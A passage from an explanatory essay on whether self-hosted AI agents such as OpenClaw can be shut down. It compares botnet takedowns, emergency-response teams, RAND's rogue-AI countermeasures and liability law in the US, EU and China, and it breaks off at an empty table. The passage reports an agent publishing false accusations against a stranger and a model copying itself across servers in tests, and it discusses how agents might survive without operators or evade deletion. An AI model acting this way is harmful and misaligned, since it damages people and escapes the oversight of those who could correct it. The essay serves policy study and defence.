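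Outsiders can also act against these agents through their money. Qu and colleagues point out that a cryptocurrency wallet, unlike a bank account, can't be disabled. But issuers can freeze some of the tokens in it, and a reseller or hosting company can refuse its payments. Qu and colleagues also expect early versions of these agents to share a wallet with their developers, who will want some of the profits. The developer could then stop all the copies by withdrawing the money, and investigators might be able to trace the developer through the wallet.

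They answer the objection that companies and governments will prevent such agents by arguing that central control affects how common the agents are but can't rule them out. That is probably right, but how common they are matters a good deal. Fewer agents would mean fewer victims, and an agent that had to keep moving between hosts would have less time to earn the money it needs to keep running.

### Which conditions home-run agents meet

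Most agents that people run at home are at level 1, as MJ Rathbun was. The table compares an ordinary OpenClaw agent with the conditions for spreading or surviving without an operator.

| Condition | Does an ordinary home-run agent meet it? |
|---|---|
| Works for long periods without supervision | Yes, if the operator lets it |
| Reads text written by strangers' agents | Only if it has access to email, public websites or shared chats |
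| Can rewrite its own standing instructions | Yes, by default |
| Can copy its files to another computer | Yes, if it has a login there |
| Can take its model along | Only with an open-weight model and a second machine that has enough memory |
| Earns what it costs to run | No well-documented case of lasting self-sufficiency |
| Replaces copies faster than others remove them | No documented case |

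Agents that people run at home are thus much closer to spreading instructions than to surviving without their operators. An operator can bring an agent closer to surviving alone by supplying what it can't get for itself. At $1 an hour for the model, $10,000 would last almost 14 months. If an operator paid that in advance and then lost interest, the agent would keep running without earning anything until the money ran out or one of the companies it paid closed its account.

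## What the shutdown of botnets shows

A botnet is a large group of computers that somebody has secretly infected with software to control them together. Police and companies have cut criminals off from hundreds of thousands of these computers in a single operation, and in some cases have also deleted the software from machines whose owners never knew it was there. These operations are the strongest evidence against the claim that nobody can stop software on other people's computers, so it matters how far the same methods would work on agents.

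The table compares four operations. The Conficker figures come from The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned. The GameOver Zeus figures come mainly from the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*, and the PlugX figures come from the department's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. American prosecutors gave the Emotet figure in January 2021.

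| Botnet | Infected computers | What the defenders took over | Legal authority | Time taken | What survived or returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | 5 to 13 million, a year after its release | The web addresses where the worm looked for orders | None of its own; volunteers relied on the registries that manage web addresses | Began within weeks of the release in November 2008 and was still going in 2010 | Millions of infected machines |
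| GameOver Zeus | 500,000 to 1 million | The traffic between infected machines and the criminals | Civil and criminal court orders in Pittsburgh | Takeover on 30 May 2014, nearly complete by July | Two-thirds of the infections in July, and a new version |
| Emotet | 1.6 million over about ten months | The command servers | Court orders in several countries | Seizure in January 2021, deletion in April | A new version in November 2021 |
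| PlugX (one version) | About 4,258 in the United States, and thousands worldwide | The command server | French police powers and nine American warrants | September 2023 to January 2025 | The hacking group |

### Cutting off the orders

The Conficker worm infected Windows computers whose owners had not installed a fix that Microsoft released four weeks before the worm appeared. Each infected machine calculated a new list of 250 web addresses every day and checked them for instructions. The worm's author had to register only one of those addresses to reach the machines. ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* (2010) explains that using names instead of fixed numerical addresses made the network harder to take down.

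Researchers worked out the formula that generated the lists of addresses, so they could register or block the addresses first. FireEye, a security company, had done the same to another botnet, Srizbi, in late 2008, but it could not pay for the registrations indefinitely, and the criminals regained control after about two weeks. To avoid a repeat, Microsoft, anti-virus companies, academics and ICANN formed the Conficker Working Group, which had no official sponsor. According to *Cyber Security Community Joins Forces to Defeat Conficker Worm*, the plan meant bending the rules on domain names, because the contracts for .com, .net and .org limited what their registries could do on their own.

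The author responded within weeks with a new version that generated 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 top-level domains, many of them national ones such as .cn. The group had less than three weeks to get cooperation from over 100 countries.

The longer list made far more work for the defenders, but it also made each of their mistakes less serious. A machine with the old version tried every address on its list, so a single missed address could have reached the whole network. A machine with the new version tried only 500 of the 50,000 addresses, or 1%. One missed address would therefore have reached about 10,000 out of a million machines that day, and ten missed addresses about 96,000. However, the new version could also pass updates directly between infected machines, so the machines that received new orders could have spread them to the rest.

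The Rendon Group reports that nearly everyone it interviewed thought the working group had kept the botnet's author from controlling it. All 15 interviewees were members of the working group, so they were judging their own work. The success was also incomplete, because in April 2009 the author installed a program that sold fake anti-virus software on some of the machines, apparently after renting them out to another criminal group.

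The members thought their biggest failure was not cleaning the infected computers. The worm used encryption to reject orders from anyone but its author, so a researcher who owned one of the addresses could not tell it to delete itself. Cleaning was up to the computers' owners, many of whom used counterfeit copies of Windows and were less likely to install fixes. No one has publicly identified the author.

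### Why central servers are easier to seize

In a botnet with a central server, every infected machine needs the server's address to receive commands. Investigators can find that address by studying one copy of the software, and whoever controls the server can command all the machines.

Hackers working for the Chinese government used the PlugX malware to steal information from computers in the United States, Europe and Asia. Sekoia, a French security company, discovered their server in September 2023, according to Courthouse News, and French police had control of it by July 2024. Sekoia also found that PlugX contained a command to delete itself. The FBI tested the command and found that it didn't affect the computers' legitimate functions or collect their contents. It then obtained warrants to send the command to infected computers in the United States.

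The owners learned about the deletion afterwards from their internet providers. TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers* explains that the FBI did not warn them because the hackers might then have made changes.

Emotet, which criminals used to install other malicious software, also depended on servers. Police in several countries seized the servers and sent the infected machines an update that removed Emotet on 25 April 2021. The criminals still had their skills and contacts, and they began building a new network that November.

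GameOver Zeus stole banking details, and the FBI estimated the losses at more than $100 million. Security companies had routinely tracked and blocked the central servers of earlier Zeus versions, according to MajorGeeks' *'Operation Tovar' disrupts GameOver Zeus botnet and Cryptolocker*. In GameOver Zeus, infected machines passed orders and stolen data to one another, so if investigators seized one machine, the others could go around it. Dell SecureWorks' *Gameover Zeus re-emerges without peer-to-peer capability* points out that a machine that couldn't reach any others had a backup, a calculated list of addresses like Conficker's. Defenders had to deal with both the peer-to-peer network and the backup.

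The court orders let the authorities redirect the machines' requests to substitute servers. Police from more than ten countries took part, along with security companies. Shadowserver, which helped run the servers, dates the takeover to 30 May 2014, almost three years after GameOver Zeus first appeared. In July, the U.S. Department of Justice told the court that all or nearly all the active machines were communicating only with the substitute server, according to *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*.

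The software itself was still on most of the computers in the botnet. CRN's *DOJ* reports that the number of infected systems fell 31%, from 200,407 in early June to 137,863 on 7 July. Owners and internet providers removed the software, using the addresses that the FBI had collected from the substitute servers.

On 10 July the criminals began sending out a new version that no longer used the peer-to-peer network, which the authorities still controlled. It went back to central servers, which it looked for at 1,000 addresses it calculated each day. Dell SecureWorks registered one of those addresses, and 177 infected machines contacted it in twelve hours. The operation had cut the criminals off from nearly all their machines, but they were still free to start again.

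### Could police do the same to agents?

The machines in a botnet share a command channel, while each self-hosted agent takes instructions from its own operator. Cutting an agent off from its operator would also achieve less. A botnet machine mostly sits idle when it can't reach its commander, but an agent keeps working because its tasks and schedule are on its own disk. Agents that depend on a commercial model are more like a botnet with a central server, because they need the provider's service. Agents with local models have neither a central server nor the peer-to-peer connections that the authorities used against GameOver Zeus.

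OpenClaw's automatic updater is the closest thing to a command that reaches many agents. It could do most of the technical work of a PlugX-style deletion, but only on machines whose operators have turned it on.

Police could also get in through a software flaw that many agents share. OpenClaw has had serious flaws, and many owners were slow to install the fixes. But the flaw that the project fixed in January 2026 worked only if the operator clicked a malicious link, so police would have had to trick each operator separately. To use a flaw that needs no click, police would have to keep it secret from the foundation, which would leave every user vulnerable to criminals who found it. Defenders in the botnet operations did not face this choice, because they used the criminals' own channels.

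The biggest difference is that the owner of an infected computer doesn't want the software there. The Justice Department could tell the court that PlugX's victims were typically unaware of it and that deleting it would leave everything they used intact. An operator has installed OpenClaw on purpose and may use it to run their business. Deleting it would also erase the memory and settings it had built up.

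Police lose much of the legal ground for a mass operation when owners have installed the agents themselves. Since December 2016, American rules of criminal procedure have let one judge approve remote searches of hacked computers nationwide, if computers in at least five judicial districts have been damaged without authorisation. An agent that its owner installed doesn't meet that condition. To enter a machine, police would need evidence that its operator had used the agent for a crime, and the warrant would cover only that operator's equipment. They would still have to notify the operator of the search, as in the PlugX case, though a judge could let them delay the notice.

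Warrants also apply only within the country that issues them. The nine PlugX warrants covered computers in the United States, and the French police had to lead the wider operation. An American court could not authorise police to access the many OpenClaw machines at Chinese hosting companies.

A single criminal group also controls each botnet, so one operation takes hundreds of thousands of machines away from that group. Self-hosted agents have thousands of unconnected operators, most of whom have done nothing wrong, and stopping one would not affect the others. But no criminal can turn all these agents against a target with one order, as Conficker's author might have done.

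Some agents could come to resemble a botnet, though. If an attacker used a flaw to take over thousands of gateways, the gateways would share a common channel, their owners would be unwilling, and one group would be to blame. Police could then use the established methods, and could remove the attacker's access without deleting the agents. An agent that copied itself onto hacked servers would also be there against the owners' wishes, so authorities would have a legal ground for removing the copies. But unlike PlugX, the copies might not accept a command to delete themselves.

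Speed would be a problem in both cases. The PlugX operation took 16 months from the discovery of the server to the last deletion. In Palisade's tests on deliberately vulnerable servers, a model copied itself through machines in four countries in under three hours.

### From the Morris worm to an emergency team for agents

When something spreads that fast, much depends on whether the people who could stop it already know one another, and in 1988 few of them did. On 2 November Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that entered Unix computers through flaws in common programs and by guessing passwords. It checked whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it kept running regardless, so copies piled up until the machines were too slow to use. The usual estimate, a rough guess, is that it affected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet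 at the time.

Researchers at Berkeley, MIT and other universities analyzed the worm and wrote fixes within a day or two. But many sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves, which cut them off from the email that carried the fixes, and the researchers had no other agreed way to reach them.

Before the end of the year DARPA, the American military's research agency, paid for a permanent team at Carnegie Mellon University. The team, now called the CERT Coordination Center, took reports of attacks from anyone at any hour, told software makers about flaws, and published warnings and fixes. It could not enter anyone's computer or order anyone to act. Other countries and many companies set up similar teams.

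A body like this for agents could be useful without new powers. Shambaugh, who didn't know which companies to contact, could have sent one report to an emergency team, which could have forwarded it to the large model providers and GitHub the same day. If harmful instructions were spreading between agents, the team could circulate the text for providers and websites to search for, and send operators a warning to add to their agents' files. The team would need to check the evidence before passing it on, as would providers that share reports with one another.

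Conficker shows that a response team alone is not enough. CERT had existed for twenty years by then, and the defenders still had to build a group from personal contacts. Its members recommended several changes for next time:

- an official channel for alerting the government, because relying on personal networks was neither sufficient nor prudent
- two or three paid staff to keep track of the volunteers' work
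- a neutral place to store the data, with rules for sharing it agreed early
- more attention to cleaning infected machines from the start

The Conficker group succeeded largely because it persuaded ICANN and the national registries to cooperate, and together they controlled all the addresses the worm could use. No similarly small group controls everything an AI agent could use, so a team trying to shut down agents would also need contacts at many more companies.

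Existing plans only partly cover this. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a centre for sharing information about threats to AI security and called for federal incident-response teams to prepare for AI. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which runs CERT, had already set up a response team for AI systems in 2023. These efforts mainly address flaws in AI systems and attacks on them. An agent that harms somebody else while working as its operator intended is a different problem, because the operator may not want help.

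*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of Robot Insurgency, an exercise in which RAND, an American research organisation, simulated a much larger emergency. Participants played the president's senior national security advisers after rogue AI agents had launched a worldwide cyberattack. They had to work out what the attack meant for national security, discuss the options and recommend a response.

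An exercise for advisers to the president tests decisions at the top of government, so it can't show how long GitHub, a model provider and a hosting company would take to find and stop one agent together. A drill to measure that could be cheap. The organisers could run a harmless test agent that uses several models and accounts, give each company only the information a victim would have, and time how long the agent kept running.

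### RAND's last resorts

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers what the United States could do if such preparations failed. He assumes an AI that is outside human control, has spread or is about to spread around the world, and poses an imminent threat to humanity and the American government. He looks only at measures that could reach the whole world and that the United States could take quickly and alone. He therefore leaves out measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which he thinks would probably be better whenever the authorities can identify specific targets.

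A nuclear warhead that explodes in space produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits below. At its strongest, the pulse could induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, enough to destroy small components. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field tenfold, and many large computing centres might be similarly protected. Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

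The pulses could destroy power grids and communications that people would need to fight the AI and stay alive. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that this option may not be viable, because it is extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold.

The largest networks share routes to different parts of the internet with one another. If they all withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. To cause this, the American government would have to control nearly all of the companies that run these networks at the same moment, and many are outside the United States.

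The domain name system, which translates domain names into numerical addresses, would be easier to attack. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But stored copies of the system's records would keep most domain names working for about a day, and a capable AI could use numerical addresses directly. The Conficker group could contain a worm by blocking domain names because the worm depended on them.

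Vermeer says it would be impossible to physically disconnect the whole internet quickly enough to be useful. The internet has over 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some major cables would disrupt most traffic, but data could still travel over private links and satellites.

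Any shutdown would also disrupt banking, emergency services and industry. It would slow the AI's spread without removing it, and people would have to organise the removal without the internet. The disconnected sites had the same problem in 1988, on a much smaller scale.

Vermeer describes two kinds of program that could be sent after a rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer" AI would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. He thinks this approach is more likely to work than the others, but calls it highly speculative. Giving the hunter enough independence to succeed might mean losing control of it too. But it could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have only stolen resources.

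In August 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm that deleted the Blaster worm and installed Microsoft's fix. It generated so much traffic while looking for machines to repair that it disrupted networks.

Vermeer suggests combining the measures, perhaps sending in the hunters first, then restricting the internet, and using nuclear weapons only if everything else fails. Even this might not be enough, and Barnett agrees, noting that some data centres are shielded against electromagnetic pulses. Vermeer advises preventing such an AI from arising and planning with other countries in advance, so that governments could respond locally and together.

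None of these measures would make sense against the agents that people run at home today. Shutting down the internet would stop an agent like MJ Rathbun from posting, but it would also cut off everyone else, and an agent with a local model could resume its schedule when the connection returned.

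## Laws on operators, providers, model weights and chips

A court, unlike model providers, websites and the OpenClaw Foundation, can order a named person to switch off an agent and punish them if they refuse. But somebody first has to find the operator, and the agent's conduct has to break a law.

Suppose, as a hard case, that an anonymous operator runs an agent at home on a Mac mini, using OpenClaw and an open-weight model, and the agent publishes false accusations against a stranger. Laws on operators apply most directly to this case, and laws on chips least directly.

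### Suing or prosecuting the operator

In the United States, the victim would probably sue for defamation. A private person has to show that somebody published a false statement of fact about them and was at least negligent about whether it was true. In the matplotlib case, the agent's claim that Shambaugh had acted out of ego was probably an opinion, which American law protects, but the details it invented might count as false statements of fact.

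The operator could argue that the agent wrote the post and that they never saw it. Air Canada similarly suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions after the chatbot misinformed a customer, Jake Moffatt, about refunds on bereavement fares. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this in 2024 and awarded Moffatt compensation. In California, a law called AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit on the ground that the AI acted autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care.

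A victim who doesn't know the operator's name can sue "John Doe" and ask the court for a subpoena ordering a company that might know the name to disclose it. To decide whether to identify an anonymous writer, many American courts follow a version of the test from the New Jersey case *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001). The victim must try to notify the writer, identify the exact statements at issue and produce evidence for the claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case against the writer's right to speak anonymously. Federal privacy law lets a company disclose a customer's name and address in response to a subpoena, but generally not the contents of their messages.

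In the test case, no model provider has billing details. GitHub or another host would have an email address and some network addresses, and an internet provider might be able to match one of those network addresses to a household. An operator who used a disposable mailbox and hid their network address could remain unknown. Tracing an operator this way usually takes weeks or months, while MJ Rathbun was active for six days after its attack. Even when the operator has been identified, American judges rarely forbid publication before a trial, though they may order the removal of a post that a court has found defamatory.

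Police with a search warrant could seize the Mac mini, which would stop the agent without its operator's cooperation. To get a warrant they need evidence of a crime, and harassment offences usually require intent. The federal stalking law, for example, covers online conduct only if the person acted more than once and meant to harm, harass or intimidate the victim. If nobody told the agent to attack Shambaugh, which he thinks is 75% likely, its operator probably committed no such offence that night. Leaving the agent running after learning of the attack would be easier to hold against them.

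### Negligence, strict liability or insurance

Under the ordinary rule of negligence, an operator pays only if they were careless. American judges sometimes treat a precaution as necessary when it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent:

cost of precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unsupervised agent has a 2% chance each year of publishing something that does $50,000 of damage. The expected harm is $1,000 a year. If the operator reads every post before publication, the chance falls to 0.2% and the expected harm to $100. The review costs $600 a year in the operator's time and prevents $900 of expected harm, so an operator who skips it is negligent. If the operator does the review and a bad post still gets through, the operator owes nothing and the victim bears the loss.

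Strict liability would make operators pay for harm their agents cause even if they were careful, as California does with the owners of dogs that bite. Victims would not have to prove what a careful operator would have done, which is hard to establish for a technology this new. Operators would also have a reason to run fewer agents, since even careful use could cost them money. But hobbyists whose agents rarely hurt anyone would face the same rule, and some might respond by hiding their names.

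Neither rule works well on people with little money. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that people who can't pay for the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it. If the operator in the example has only $5,000, they can't lose more than that, so the review saves them 1.8% of $5,000, or $90 a year, and they would not spend $600 on it.

Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, the premium would be $1,000 a year without the review and $100 with it, so the review would be worth doing. The insurer would have to check that the operator read the posts, perhaps through logs. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability, insurance requirements and punitive damages, to make developers pay for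 risks so large that nobody could compensate the victims afterwards. He is mainly concerned with companies that build advanced systems, rather than individuals running agents on a Mac mini.

Compulsory car insurance works partly because police can stop a car and read its number plate. Agents have no equivalent unless websites start to require agent identifiers, so an uninsured operator would be discovered only after doing harm. A model provider could ask its customers for proof of insurance, but the operator in the test case has no provider.

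People harmed by an agent are even less likely to get compensation from the developers of its framework. OpenClaw's MIT licence disclaims liability for damage. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective software without proof of carelessness, but it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that sells a product built on OpenClaw could still be liable. The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, so an owner whose agent deleted her personal email might have a claim. It does not cover damage to a person's reputation.

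### The EU AI Act and people who run agents at home

The EU's AI Act, the broadest law on AI in force, places no duties on most private operators. Its duties for "deployers" cover people and organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, except "in the course of a personal non-professional activity". Under Article 2(10), the Act also "does not apply to obligations of deployers who are natural persons" using AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Both passages are in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act that incorporates the changes of July 2026. The law firm Freshfields also reads the deployer's role as strictly limited to professional use.

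Recital 13 of the EU AI Act, an explanatory paragraph, acknowledges that a system may affect people other than its deployer, but keeps the exception for private users. National market surveillance authorities enforce the Act's rules on AI systems. The operator of the agent on the Mac mini has no deployer's duties, so the authorities would have no breach of those duties to act on. The exception would not apply if the operator used the same agent to run a business.

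Article 2(12) also exempts AI systems released under open-source licences, which let anyone use and change them. The exemption doesn't cover systems "placed on the market or put into service as high-risk AI systems", or any that fall under Article 5, which lists banned practices, or Article 50, which requires transparency. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the exemption surprisingly limited. Under Article 50, providers must design systems meant to deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. This could apply to many OpenClaw agents.

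In the Act, a provider is whoever develops a system and supplies it, or puts it into service, under their own name. The provider might be the OpenClaw Foundation or a company that sells a version of the software. An operator who rebuilt an agent for their own use might also qualify, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes "own use" and Article 2(10) exempts only deployers. This reading would stretch a law written mainly for products. It would also add little in a case like Shambaugh's, since MJ Rathbun disclosed that it was an AI agent.

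European data protection law has a narrower exception for private life than the AI Act. In 2003 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had put information about her colleagues on a website. The court held that publishing personal data to an unlimited audience was not a purely personal or household activity. A European operator whose agent published a profile of a stranger could therefore be subject to data protection law while exempt from the AI Act's duties for deployers. If a national data protection authority could identify the operator, it could order them to erase the profile.

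### China's restrictions and subsidies

China has told some people, mainly state employees, not to install OpenClaw. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report from March, describes notices warning government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, against installing the software on office devices. Some notices told staff who had already installed it to inform their superiors, so that the organisation could check the software and perhaps remove it.

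Some notices barred employees from installing OpenClaw even on personal phones that used the company's network, while others only required prior approval. One source told Bloomberg that a ban extended to the families of military personnel. The sources were anonymous, and the industry ministry and the body that supervises state-owned companies did not immediately respond to questions. According to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*, the ministry published security advice for OpenClaw users through its vulnerability database, and the central bank separately warned about AI in finance.

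In the same weeks, local governments were offering subsidies for the use of OpenClaw. In *China's OpenClaw push*, Cheng (2026) counted six districts that published draft subsidy plans, starting with Longgang in Shenzhen on 7 March. Hefei's high-tech zone offered up to 10 million yuan in computing vouchers, data and equity support, and Wuxi's offered up to 5 million yuan for manufacturing-related uses. Cheng argues that districts now compete to attract running agents, as they once did to attract firms and staff.

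The Longgang District government's *Longgang helps global AI developers launch at 'zero cost'* lists support of up to 2 million yuan (about $290,800) for companies that contribute key code to leading international AI communities. One-person start-ups would get three months of free computing power and a 30% subsidy on their use of large models, up to 1 million yuan a year. Shenzhen Government Online also mentions "Lobster service zones", where people could have OpenClaw set up for free.

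The two policies are compatible if Beijing's main worry is state data. An employer can enforce a ban because it owns the computers, runs the network and can discipline staff. None of those controls apply to a private citizen's Mac mini on a home connection, and in Longgang the owner might have qualified for help with the installation. Chinese law already requires people to give their real names for phone numbers and internet access, which would give the government one advantage over an American court.

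National rules have since moved towards managing agents rather than banning them. At the end of March, the committee that sets China's cybersecurity standards published a draft guide for agents like OpenClaw. MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* (2026) reports that the draft addressed individual users as well as organisations, covered every stage from installation to removal, and dealt with "shadow agents" that employees run without approval. Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* describes the final version, dated 1 July, as directed at organisations.

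On 8 May, three government bodies issued a broader policy, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where agents may operate and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For everyday entertainment and office work, the policy will rely on self-assessment, platforms' rules and industry self-regulation. It also proposes research into registration platforms that would give agents digital identities.

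Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider fears of runaway agents overstated, because people can still limit an agent's computing power, credit and permissions, or shut it down. That argument is reasonable for an agent in a state bank, but on a home computer the operator is the person who would impose those limits.

### Duties on companies that develop models

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill mainly covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a way to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. That meant stopping the training, the model and all its copies and modified versions, but only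 those the developer controlled. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that failed to comply.

Wiener amended the bill to make clear that the shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control. Open-source developers had read an earlier draft as requiring them to shut down copies that other people had downloaded. Nobody can do that with published weights, so such a duty would in effect have banned publishing them. As amended, the duty would not have covered the copy that the operator of the test agent downloaded. Most models that fit on a home computer would also have cost too little to train for the bill to cover them.

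Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and that smaller models could prove equally dangerous. That criticism applies to agents that harass people, because they don't need a huge model. But extending the duty to small models would not have helped with copies outside the developer's control.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has no shutdown requirement. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law that takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.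 An attack on one person's reputation would not normally count as a reportable incident under either law.

Federal law requires less of developers. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report on the training of very large models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and by October 2026 Congress had not passed a general law in its place. Congress did pass the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours after the person shown reports that they did not consent to publication. This would work even if an agent with a local model posted the images, because the duty falls on the platform. The act does not cover false accusations in text.

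The EU has broader powers over models. Article 53 of its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose a "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

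A recall under the Act need not reach the Mac mini. Osborne Clarke's text describes a recall of an AI system as a measure "aiming to achieve" its return, or to disable it or take it out of service, once the provider has made it available to deployers. Private users are not deployers, so it is doubtful that a recall would cover them. A developer also has no list of everyone who has downloaded its weights. It could publish a warning and delete the official copy, but the operator could ignore both.

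### Restricting the release of weights

Nobody can take back published weights, so a law would have to apply before publication. Barnett wants governments to prevent anyone from training catastrophically dangerous models. He includes models that could cause a catastrophe directly, help to build a model that does, or be modified to do either. He considers developing such a model about as hard to undo as releasing it, so if one already existed, governments would have to monitor how people ran models, including on small clusters of chips.

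Small groups could also leak a model or share it secretly. Barnett therefore recommends that developers report their models' capabilities to governments, with protection for employees who raise concerns, so that officials learn about a dangerous model before its release. He argues for acting early because nobody knows in advance which capability will prove too dangerous. This uncertainty also makes it hard to write a release limit that doesn't ban useful models too.

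In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. It exempted weights that a developer had already published. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. A US law against publishing weights might conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. American appeals courts have treated source code as protected speech, but it is unsettled whether that protection extends to the billions of numbers in a weights file.

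For a ban on publishing model weights to work, other countries would have to agree to it as well. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba. If the United States alone banned publication, an American operator could still download GLM or Qwen unless the country also blocked foreign downloads. Even a worldwide ban would not remove the model already on the test agent's disk.

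### Tracking chips

Governments could control the hardware that runs the models. Barnett's proposal begins with a ban on training runs above a set amount of computing power. To enforce it, countries would move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips and let other countries verify what they were doing. He thinks this is still feasible because a few factories make nearly all the advanced chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres.

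The limit on training compute would have to keep falling, because Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lower rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years. At the higher rate, it would take less than 2 × 10^24 after one year. Developers could also get around the limit by splitting training between many small clusters. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for the traffic such training would produce, though skilled groups might hide it. He also expects that governments would need to restrict some AI research.

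For new chips, Barnett proposes built-in location checks that a buyer cannot switch off. He also suggests limiting what small buyers can buy directly and offering them access to chips through the cloud. The chips would then stay in large data centres, where governments could find them. A location check could show that a chip was in a particular flat, but not that it was running an agent that harassed someone.

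None of this would stop the agent on the Mac mini. Barnett would let people keep running existing models, since they are not catastrophically dangerous, and a single home computer is far smaller than the clusters he wants to consolidate. Limits on sales to small buyers would affect home agents only if they covered gaming cards and ordinary computers with enough memory, a much broader measure. Even if nobody could buy a new machine of this kind, about a third of the existing ones would still work after five years, assuming a fifth of those remaining wore out each year (0.8^5 ≈ 33%).

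Cloud access would give hosting companies more power over future agents. An operator who rents a chip can lose it when the hosting company suspends the account, just as an operator who uses Claude can lose access to Claude. Barnett sees this as a benefit because cloud access keeps the hardware where governments can find and monitor it. Supporters of open models want to avoid this kind of dependence on a company.

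### The case for open models and private computing

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the commercial case for open models in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024). He argued that organisations need models they can adapt, run themselves and keep using without depending on one supplier, and that many can't send sensitive data to another company. He also wanted to prevent a few companies from holding most of the power over AI. Meta had an interest in this argument, because it benefits when its rivals can't charge for something it gives away. A year later, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released. But the dependence he described is real, as OpenClaw users found in April 2026 when Anthropic changed the terms of their subscriptions.

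Researchers without that commercial interest have made similar arguments. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues list wider scientific access, more competition and more independent scrutiny among the benefits of open models. They argue that policymakers should look at marginal risk, meaning the additional harm people can do with open models compared with closed models and ordinary tools such as web search. For most kinds of misuse they examined, they found too little evidence to measure this risk.

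By that standard, open weights added little to the attack on Shambaugh, since its operator used several commercial providers. Open weights would matter more if those providers became good at cutting off abusive customers. Open-weight models have also improved since 2024, and one that can turn a new security fix into a working attack may add more risk than the models Kapoor and his co-authors studied.

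In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications policy, recommended against restricting open weights at that time. It wanted officials to collect evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. Barnett would reply that a government may recognise the danger only after somebody has published the model. Waiting preserves the benefits of openness, but by then it may be too late to restrict the model.

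Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), arguing that trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands would require intrusive surveillance, concentrate power and leave society dependent on a small number of companies. They prefer to strengthen defences where AI could do harm. For agents that people run on their own computers, that could mean requiring independent approval for risky actions on websites, although this would not stop an agent from publishing false accusations on a blog.

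Montana's Right to Compute Act, signed in April 2025, lets the state restrict people's lawful use of their own computing resources only if the restriction is necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest in public health or safety. The state could still take legal action against an operator for harming somebody, but a general ban on home agents would be hard to defend.

The table compares the main legal options, with the test agent in mind.

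| Option | What it would stop | Main cost | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
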